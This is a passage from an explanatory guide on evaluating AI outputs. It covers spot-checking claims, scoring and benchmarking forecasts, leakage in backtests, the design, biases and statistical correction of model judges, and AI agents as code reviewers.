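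A source can support a claim that is false. If the courier marks parcels as delivered when they leave the depot, the 12% figure is wrong even though it appears in the report. A claim can also be true when the cited source doesn't mention it. Comparing an answer with its sources therefore shows only whether they support it. To better judge whether the answer is true, the checker needs sources that obtained their information independently, so ten news articles based on the same press release count as one source.

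Even judging whether a claim is supported is hard, as the specialists' mistakes in the audit-then-score study showed. Each claim in that study also took about 25 minutes of work, so most people will check only some of the claims in a long answer.

### What a partial check is worth

Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, five of them false, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The answer passes only if all five false claims are among the ten that the reviewer doesn't check. The probability of this is

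$$\frac{10}{20}\times\frac{9}{19}\times\frac{8}{18}\times\frac{7}{17}\times\frac{6}{16}\approx 0.016$$

So the answer passes about 1.6% of the time. If the same five false claims are among 100, the reviewer leaves 90 unchecked, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{90}{100}\times\frac{89}{99}\times\frac{88}{98}\times\frac{87}{97}\times\frac{86}{96}\approx 0.58$$

The reviewer does the same amount of work, but the longer answer passes 58% of the time.

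For an answer with $n$ claims, of which $f$ are false and the reviewer checks $b$, Bańka and Chudziak write the chance of passing as

$$q = \binom{n-f}{b}\bigg/\binom{n}{b}$$

They call the probability that an answer is reliable, given that it passed, the *Predictive Value of Pass*. If $p$ is the probability that the answer was reliable before the check,

$$\text{PVP} = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

Bayes' rule applies again, with a sensitivity of 1 because an answer without false claims always passes. Suppose half of all answers are reliable, meaning that every claim is right, and the rest each contain five false claims. If it passes, the 20-claim answer is 98% likely to be reliable, but the 100-claim answer is only 63% likely to be.

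Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on documents they assembled from FEVEROUS claims. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, and unreliable ones also contained a fixed number of false or unsupported claims. For each setting, they made 1,000 documents of each type and simulated 20 random checks per document. These are the results for unreliable documents with two false or unsupported claims, when each check covered five claims.

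| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass | All documents that pass | Passing documents that are reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 82% |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 53% |

Adding correct claims made documents more likely to pass and made a pass less informative. With 80 claims, a pass raised the probability that a document was reliable only from 50% to 53%. Checking more claims made a pass more informative, but only gradually. For 80-claim documents with five bad claims, checking ten claims instead of three raised the Predictive Value of Pass from 55% to 67%. The results on FEVER were almost identical.

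The close match between the experiments and the formula is unsurprising because the simulated reviewer used the datasets' own labels and never made a mistake, which made the experiments like drawing coloured balls from an urn. They confirm the arithmetic but don't show how errors occur in real AI answers.

The formula also gives a rule for how much to check. To keep the chance that an unreliable answer passes at about $q_0$, the reviewer needs to check roughly

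$$b \approx \frac{n}{f}\ln\frac{1}{q_0}$$

claims, so checking has to grow in proportion to the length of the answer if the number of false claims stays the same. If half of all documents are reliable and the others have two bad claims, a Predictive Value of Pass of 80% requires checking 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90%, the numbers are 7 and 53.

Length matters much less if the number of false claims grows with it. When a fifth of the claims in unreliable documents were false, increasing the length from 10 claims to 80 lowered the Predictive Value of Pass only from 82% to 76%. Long answers are difficult to judge when they are almost entirely right.

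But the formula assumes that long answers are as likely to be reliable as short ones, which seems optimistic. Suppose instead that each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false. A 20-claim answer then has a 67% chance of being completely right, and a 100-claim answer has a 13% chance. If a reviewer checks ten claims in either answer and finds no errors, its chance rises to 82% or 16%, respectively.

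Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a reviewer checks 10 randomly chosen claims from an answer with five false claims, and passes the answer if they find no errors. If they notice every false claim they check, the answer passes 1.6% of the time when it contains 20 claims and 58% of the time when it contains 100. If they miss one in five of the false claims they check, those rates rise to 6% and 65%. When a model does the checking, a team has to measure and correct for its errors too.

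It makes sense to check every claim that the decision depends on, then a random sample of the rest. Asking for a shorter answer also helps. The required Predictive Value of Pass depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If accepting an unreliable answer does four times as much harm as accepting a reliable one does good, the reviewer should accept only when the Predictive Value of Pass is at least 80%.

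### Scoring forecasts

Even after the event, a single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the model that gave a 70% chance of faster UK growth will score $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if growth rises and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

If the true probability of an event is $p$ and the forecaster states $s$, the expected score is

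$$p(1-p) + (s-p)^2$$

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so no forecaster can avoid it. The second penalises stating the wrong probability, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Counting hits and misses doesn't give them this incentive, since it treats 51% and 99% as the same prediction. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) criticises several studies of AI forecasting for scoring this way.

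Suppose the true probability is 70%, and a second model forecasts 90%. The second model's expected score is worse, at 0.25 compared with 0.21. But if growth rises, which has a 70% chance of happening, the second model scores 0.01 and beats the first model's 0.09. Over ten independent events of this kind, the second model still wins or ties 38% of the time. The expected gap between the two models reaches twice its standard error after about 84 events.

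Testing a forecaster on many related events can be no more informative than testing it on one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a set of questions about American politics that nearly all depend on who wins the next presidential election. If the race is even, a forecaster that answers every question as if one candidate were certain to win has a 50% chance of an excellent score, and is much more likely to top the ranking than one that gives its honest probabilities.

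A good forecaster should also be *calibrated*, which means that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, but calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another says 80% on 50 days, of which 40 are wet, and 20% on the other 50, of which 10 are wet. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.16, and is more useful to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

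### Logical consistency

Some forecasts contradict each other, so they can't all be right. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and gives 0.5 to the event not happening. Someone betting on those probabilities would be willing to pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if the event happens, and 50p for one that returns £1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost £1.10 and return exactly £1, so the bettor loses 10p either way. The check only requires asking the model for both probabilities, so it works as well for an event in 2040 as for one next week.

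Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this idea to ten logical rules. They score each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee in a type of market where prices near 0 or 1 are especially sensitive. For an event and its opposite, with stated probabilities $a$ and $b$, the profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

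Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give 0.057. The sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair is a much more serious mistake because a 1% probability is very different from an 11% probability.

The study tested 2024 models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, on two sets of questions, one from prediction sites and one generated from news articles. It compared each model's inconsistency with its eventual Brier score. A correlation of 1 would mean that less consistent models were always less accurate, in exact proportion.

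| Rule | Correlation, prediction sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording the question changes nothing | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional probabilities predicted accuracy best, while the simplest rule did not predict it on the news questions. A model can satisfy the simplest rule by answering 50% to everything, but the conditional probability rule is harder to satisfy without understanding how events are related. Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few models and that better models may be better at both following the rules and forecasting accurately. For comparison, the models' error rates on a general knowledge test had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores. These correlations are also between whole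 systems, so they help someone choose a forecaster but don't show whether a particular forecast is good.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a small model's forecasts to obey one rule, the forecasts obeyed that rule better but didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent with other rules.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found something similar with GPT-5.1, which could search for news. They took questions from ForecastBench and added related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by 1% or more and by 5% or more. The second can't be more likely than the first, but separate forecasts often broke such rules. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking another model to reconcile the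 forecasts also removed every violation, but made the score 4% worse.

A model that they had trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast did much better. It removed most of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. An inconsistency is therefore most useful as a prompt to look for the mistake behind it. (Simply averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the score by 6.6%, so part of the gain could come from asking more questions.)

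### Judging the reasoning

A forecast usually comes with an explanation, which people can read long before the event. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps them judge the forecast, using over 55,000 forecasts and explanations that people submitted to a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. A language model scored each explanation for sixty patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying the situation.

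The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. The score therefore accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, and a forecast's accuracy often doesn't match the quality of its reasoning. For a forecaster's average accuracy over a season, the correlation was 0.51. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones.

Human ratings of the explanations were less useful. On forecasts with both human ratings and model scores, the human ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's scores. Raters gave much higher marks to longer explanations, but length was almost unrelated to accuracy. This could be a bigger problem with AI forecasts, because a model can write a long, polished explanation for any forecast.

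Nothing that Karvetski and colleagues tried predicted forecasters' performance better than their accuracy in the previous year. A team with a record of resolved forecasts should therefore give that record more weight than the quality of the latest explanation.

### Comparison with strong forecasters

Another way to judge a forecast is to compare it with those of people or markets with good records. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million resolved questions, which found that forecasts from four public platforms generally matched how often events happened. But the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas, so a market price isn't ground truth.

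ForecastBench makes such comparisons on a large scale. Half of its questions, such as who will win an election, come from prediction platforms. The other half come from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121 and leading models 0.122 to 0.136, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

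In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of these, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. On questions based on data, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

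These results depend on superforecasters' predictions from July 2024, so the benchmark has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that they never answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the use of such old predictions. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

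A more recent comparison with people also shows a very small gap. In the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters in the summer tournament were people.

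Systems can also score well by copying market prices. Most forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market price for questions taken from prediction platforms. In *The Copier Line* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst Dominus calculated what a forecaster would score by repeating that price. On ForecastBench's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, repeating the price would score 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so even those given the price would typically have scored higher by repeating it.

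Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because a few of so many forecasters will look good by luck. The superforecasters and Cassi's system beat the price when Dominus tested them individually. Testing them individually seems reasonable, since other people had already singled them out.

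If an AI forecast differs a lot from the price in an active market, the market is usually the safer guide unless the system has a record of beating it. A team can check whether a system improves on the market by comparing their scores on the same questions. A forecast that agrees with the market is probably decent, but it may contain no new information.

New systems can't appear on ForecastBench's main ranking for the first 50 days. Even after that, only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter for market questions stay there, according to a stability analysis that Dominus cites.

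The ranking is also less informative about other kinds of forecast. ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, while many clients want a range of possible values. Businesses often need conditional forecasts, such as how sales would change if they raised prices. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests about a year earlier, and that experts still considered them worse than top superforecasters at these questions. AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, although AI forecasters had given this only a 5% chance that summer.

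### Tests on past events

Backtesting immediately scores a system's forecasts on hundreds of past events, as long as the system hasn't had access to the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues' *Pitfalls* paper describes several ways the outcomes can leak to the system.

A tester's choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions whose answers are already known, and one of them, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. The answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Forecasters could deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another this way. Questions written from old news articles have a similar problem, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such dataset, even simple classifiers got over 80% of the answers right.

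Search engines also leak information from after the cutoff date. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using what people know now. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became widely known only after the pandemic began.

The model may also have learned the answer in training. Developers publish the date a model's training data ends, but they mean it as a warning about outdated answers, and the data can include some later information. The model's release date is a safer limit on what it could have learned.

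The UK growth forecast avoids the first problem. The statistics office publishes a figure every quarter, so a tester can include every past quarter, whatever the result. The tester should give the system a fixed archive of documents from before each date instead of a live search engine. And the test should use only figures published after the model's release, which may leave very few quarters.

Even a partial leak can distort the score. Suppose an honest forecast gives 40% to an event that later happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory of later news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score drops to 0.09, which removes three-quarters of the error. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) gives the share removed as $w(2-w)$, where $w$ is the fraction of the distance to the outcome that the forecast moves.

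In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on the same news-style documents, except that one copy's documents stated how the events turned out. A single document stating the outcome improved the average Brier score on a question by about 0.01, and 16 documents improved it by about 0.04. These leaks helped most on questions that the copy trained without them got badly wrong, so they can hide a model's worst weaknesses.

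Zhang and Stadie show that testers can't detect leaks by checking whether a model does better on events from before its training ended, though they often try to. The paper scored five leading models only on events that happened after training, and four still did significantly better on the earlier ones, because models know more about the period just before their training ended than about what came later. It also proves that testers can't distinguish this advantage from a leak using backtest data alone, however much they have.

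The tester needs another comparison, such as a similar model that can't have seen the answers. The tester can also look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the date when training ended, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of a leak in GPT-5.5, whose scores dropped by about 0.08 at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant leak in five models that had looked suspicious on the simple test, but the smallest leak they could reliably detect ranged from about 0.05 to almost 0.1, depending on the model.

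Splitting text into claims also helps when checking forecasts. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits the explanation for each forecast into separate claims and determines when each one became known. If a forecast for March relies on a fact from May, the tester can see which later information leaked. Telling the model to ignore later information isn't enough, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something.

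### Withheld trial and laboratory results

In medicine and biology, some results already exist but aren't public, and others will arrive on a known schedule. Researchers can use both to test AI judgments on questions that experts care about.

*CT Open* (2026) asks AI systems to predict the results of clinical trials. At the start of each round, it looks for trials with no public results of any kind, including in conference talks, news reports and companies' financial disclosures. It then scores the predictions for trials whose results appear during the round. This avoids most of the leaks that affect backtests, but delays the scores. It also leaves out trials whose results are published late or never. If disappointing results take longer to publish, a system could look better or worse than it would across all trials.

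The company Apodex instead hides results that already exist. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks such as predicting which drugs could treat other diseases and designing the protein shells of viruses that carry gene therapies. An AI system gets data, tools and a limited budget, but it can't access the experimental results that will determine its score. Adding specialised biomedical tools and data raised the average score on the drug task by 7.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.5 points for GPT-5.5. Each gain is the difference between the same model's scores with and without these additions, so it can't come simply from choosing a better model.

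These results are only partial evidence for doctors and patients, because a virus shell that performs well in a laboratory may not lead to a therapy that works. The company also tests its own product on its own benchmark, and a model may have seen the hidden past results in training. Apodex disqualifies attempts when it detects this.

For problems whose results may take years, Apodex also scores how the system worked, including whether it considered alternatives, corrected its errors and based its claims on evidence. The judge doesn't see the final result. This resembles scoring the explanation for a forecast, and the tournament data suggest that such scores are a better guide to a system's average performance over many tasks than to whether a particular answer is right.

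## Using a model as the judge

Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasters' explanations with a *model judge*, a language model that grades outputs. Teams use model judges mainly because experts are slow and expensive. Huyen points out that a person may need hours to read a book before checking a summary of it, while a model needs seconds. Older automatic measures are also quick but capture meaning poorly, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes model judges as an attempt to assess meaning without going back to human graders. A model judge can also grade outputs when nobody has written a right answer, so a team can run it on live traffic. It can also give reasons for its grades that someone can read later.

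### Setting up a judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* writes the verdict as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where $x$ is the output and $C$ is everything else the judge receives. Most of the design work is in choosing $C$. For the online shop's refund replies, it would include the customer's message, the order record, the refund policy and a criterion, such as "The reply promises only refunds that the policy allows." The prompt would also list the permitted verdicts and ask for a short reason.

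A team can give the judge one criterion at a time or the whole rubric at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tried both on 5,003 pairs of an output and a criterion, each with a human verdict. The study mainly used one criterion at a time, because a good impression on one criterion can raise the scores on others. This cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as giving the judge the whole rubric at once. The main findings were the same either way, so a team with a tight budget could reasonably try the whole rubric first.

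The judge should be able to answer "cannot assess". If the order record is missing, a judge that has to answer yes or no can only guess. The team should count the "cannot assess" verdicts separately, because a judge that declines the hard cases will look more accurate on the rest.

When there is a single right answer, such as a refund of £42.50, it helps to give it to the judge as a reference. The judge then only has to compare two figures instead of working out the refund itself. (If the reference is wrong, the judge will probably reject correct replies.)

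A scale with two or three levels is usually enough, because model judges can't distinguish all the levels of a finer one. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, its grades formed only three distinct groups, 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10.

Finally, the team has to keep the judge fixed. Huyen describes an application whose coherence score rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The application may have improved, or a colleague may have corrected a typo in the judge's prompt and made the judge more lenient. Scores from different tools also aren't comparable. Three popular tools offered a measure called "faithfulness", but one scored it from 1 to 5, another as 0 or 1, and the third as yes or no. A team should record the judge's prompt, model version and settings, and regrade a saved set of outputs whenever any of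 them changes.

Judging also costs money. If the same model writes each output and then grades it separately on three criteria, the team pays for four calls instead of one. Rao and Callison-Burch tested an alternative called Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. The language models they compared it with cost 16 to 325 times as much, but Jev was significantly less accurate in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

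### Faults that judges have

The best-known figures on judges' biases are from 2023, which makes them too old to describe current judges reliably. In the experiments that Huyen cites, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a 25% higher win rate. Both models also preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct answers of about 50 words.

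In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. To measure *position bias*, they showed each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without this bias would pick the answer shown first exactly half of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of half, while the small model Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69% of the time.

Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were also almost perfectly repeatable, so getting the same verdict twice is weak evidence that it is right. A better precaution is to run each comparison with the answers in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of ordinary pairs and 17% of harder ones.

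*Length bias* seems to have shrunk, but the result depends on how researchers measure it. In Norman and colleagues' data, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. However, they used only one prompt, and a correlation across ordinary answers can't separate padding from useful detail. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separated them by adding filler to some answers and cutting others short. Most of its five judges favoured longer answers overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. All five usually rated complete answers above truncated ones. For judges that also process images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding was a bigger problem than order.

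*MM-JudgeBias* also found that judges tended to give their own outputs higher scores. This is hard to interpret because a model may prefer its own text because that text is better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. In *Judging the Judges*, preferences varied between judges and didn't always favour the judge's own family of models. A team can test for self-preference bias with expert labels. If the judge accepts a larger share of its own wrong outputs than of another model's, better quality can't explain the difference.

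Judges are much weaker on problems they can't solve. Norman and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with people's preferences on the MT-Bench benchmark, and with objectively correct verdicts on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics, coding and other tasks. Some of their results follow, with kappa measuring agreement beyond chance.

| Judge | Position bias, in points | Kappa with people's preferences | Kappa with correct verdicts |
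|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.7 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on preferences and twentieth on correctness. A judge that is good at predicting which answer people will like may therefore be nearly useless for telling them which one is right. (Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning to keep the test uniform, so some judges may do better in ordinary use.)

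They also warn that raw agreement makes judges look more reliable than they are, since 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason for the gap, can't fully explain it. If the three possible verdicts were equally likely by chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, and disagreements about ties probably account for much of the remaining gap.

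### Mistakes that the judge shares with the system

A judge is least useful when it makes the same mistake as the system it is grading. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

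Suppose a judge works out its own answer and accepts any output that matches. If the judge is also wrong on half of the questions the system gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time, the judge will accept 30% of the wrong outputs. If both picked their wrong answers at random and matched a third of the time, it would accept 17%.

Kim and colleagues tested this method using several models' answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Such judges therefore make systems look more similar in accuracy than they are, and are especially unfair to a new system that is better than the judge.

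### Correcting the raw score

If a judge accepts 60% of a system's outputs, the system isn't necessarily right 60% of the time. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the judge's errors with a method that epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

Let $p$ be the true share of outputs that are right, $s$ the judge's sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. The judge accepts a share $s$ of the right outputs and $1-c$ of the wrong ones, so its raw score $r$ is on average

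$$r = p\,s + (1-p)(1-c) = p\,(s+c-1) + (1-c)$$

Subtracting $1-c$ from both sides and dividing by $s+c-1$ gives

$$p = \frac{r + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With a raw score of 60%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the estimated share of correct outputs is 0.3/0.6, or 50%. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the judge accepts 450 of them and 150 of the 500 wrong ones, for a total of 600, which matches the raw score of 60%.

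The same judge would underrate a system whose outputs were all correct, because it would accept only 90% of them. Its two kinds of error cancel out when a system is right 75% of the time, so it overrates systems below that level and underrates those above it.

To use the formula, a team needs a *calibration set*, a group of outputs that both the judge and experts have graded. Suppose it contains 100 right outputs and 100 wrong ones, and the judge then grades 1,000 new outputs. With $n$ new outputs, $m_1$ right calibration outputs and $m_0$ wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately

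$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}$$

The three terms in the numerator come from the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. In the example they are 0.00024, 0.000525 and 0.000225, which add up to 0.00099. Dividing by 0.6², or 0.36, gives 0.00275. The square root is 0.052, so the 95% interval is about 10 points either side of 50%.

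Without the correction, the team would probably report 60% plus or minus 3 points. This interval looks more precise but doesn't contain the right answer.

### When a judge earns its place

The team could instead have ignored the judge and asked its experts to label 200 outputs drawn at random. If half were right, the interval would be about 7 points either side, which is narrower than the judge's 10. Having the judge grade a million outputs instead of 1,000 would narrow its interval only to 9 points either side, because most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly.

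A better judge changes the result. The table assumes that half of the outputs are right, that the judge accepts right outputs as reliably as it rejects wrong ones, and that it grades as many new outputs as needed.

| Sensitivity and specificity | 95% interval with 200 calibration labels | Random expert labels that would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±9.2 points | 112 |
| 85% | ±7.1 points | 192 |
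| 90% | ±5.2 points | 356 |
| 95% | ±3.4 points | 853 |

The break-even point is just over 85% for both rates, but it is higher for very good or very bad systems. If 90% of outputs are right, both rates have to be about 93%.

Lee and colleagues tested seven model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was good enough to beat expert labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. So whether a judge is worth using depends on the task as well as the model.

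The simple correction is also somewhat wasteful. It uses the experts' labels only to measure the judge, although labels on a random sample also show directly how often the system is right. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares with the simple correction, uses them for both purposes. It starts with the experts' average on the labelled outputs and adjusts it according to whether the judge accepts more or fewer of the new outputs:

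$$\text{estimate} = \text{experts' average} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's score on new outputs} - \text{judge's score on labelled outputs})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge, which therefore does little harm to the estimate. With 200 random labels, 1,000 new outputs and the judge from the example, the best weight is about 0.5 and the interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate. This is narrower than the interval from either the simple correction or the experts alone, and it needs no extra labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers another method, which builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between groups of outputs.

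*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that a judge no more capable than the system it grades cannot cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, whatever correction is applied. With such a judge, 200 labels can replace at most 400 labels used without one. The bottom row of the table is possible only if the judge is better at the task than the system.

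So far, the judge has been used only to estimate one percentage. A judge can also sort next week's 10,000 replies, which 200 expert labels can't do. If half of those replies are right, the judge in the example would accept 6,000, and 75% of the accepted replies would be right. The shop could send the other 4,000 to its staff. It might also reuse the same calibration set every month instead of collecting new labels for each evaluation.

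### Comparing two systems

Reusing a calibration set is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when a system gets better or worse, as long as the judge still recognises right and wrong outputs at the same rates. A team that calibrates the judge on one system and then uses it to compare that system with another is therefore assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

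Suppose system A is correct 60% of the time and system B 55%. The judge accepts 90% of correct outputs from both systems. B's wrong outputs are more convincing, so the judge rejects only 70% of them, compared with 90% of A's wrong outputs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True share right | 60% | 55% |
| Raw score | 58% | 63% |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 47% | 55% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 55% |

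The raw scores already put the systems in the wrong order. Correcting both with B's error rates widens the false gap from 5 points to 8, because the formula divides the difference between the raw scores by $s+c-1$, which is 0.6 here. This divisor, called *Youden's J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often. The lower it is, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch.

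Fiedler found a real example with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answering biology questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it appeared 13 and 12 points behind in two judges' raw scores, and 33 and 22 points behind after correction with a shared calibration set. The 95% intervals for the corrected gaps didn't come close to zero. The judges were barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 and 0.18, but did better on Qwen's, with 0.38 and 0.53.

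Calibrating separately for each model helped only partly. The simple correction then gave an interval more than 90 points wide with either judge. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8. With such a low J, finding another judge or relying on the experts would be more sensible.

A difference in J is a warning sign, but a shared correction can give wrong results even when the difference is small. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the differences in J were small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 and 6 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero.

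Fiedler recommends reporting whether a score is raw or corrected, which correction it uses, how many calibration labels there were and whether the systems shared them. The judge's sensitivity, specificity and J also need intervals, and so does the difference in J in any comparison. For the refund replies, a short version might read: "The judge accepted 60% of 1,000 replies. After correction, we estimate that 50% were right (40% to 60%). We measured the judge on 200 replies from this system, where its sensitivity was 90% (84% to 96%) and its specificity 70% (61% to 79%)." A reader can then see that a rival system with a score of 55% isn't clearly better.

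### Models as code reviewers

Many software projects now use model judges to review code. These judges read a pull request and comment on it, and the more recent ones can also search the rest of the project and run tools first.

AI agents are sometimes the only recorded reviewers. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review. Of the rest, 59% had comments only from AI agents, so people left a recorded review on about 16% of all the pull requests. Maintainers may also have read changes without commenting, as happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

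*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects between May 2022 and February 2026. It divided each project's history into three periods: before AI reviewers, with simple language-model reviewers, and from the project's first AI agent reviewer onward.

In most projects, decisions became faster in the last period. Projects that had gradually adopted AI reviewers went from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code to 6.0. Those that had quickly adopted agents went from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining 22% of projects had used simpler AI reviewers heavily before agents arrived, and their speed didn't change significantly.

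These figures divide review time by the size of the change, and in the projects that became faster, agents tended to review larger changes. That would lower the figures even if each review took as long as before. But reviews that an agent started, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to take more than two days. That measure isn't divided by size, so at least part of the gain is probably real.

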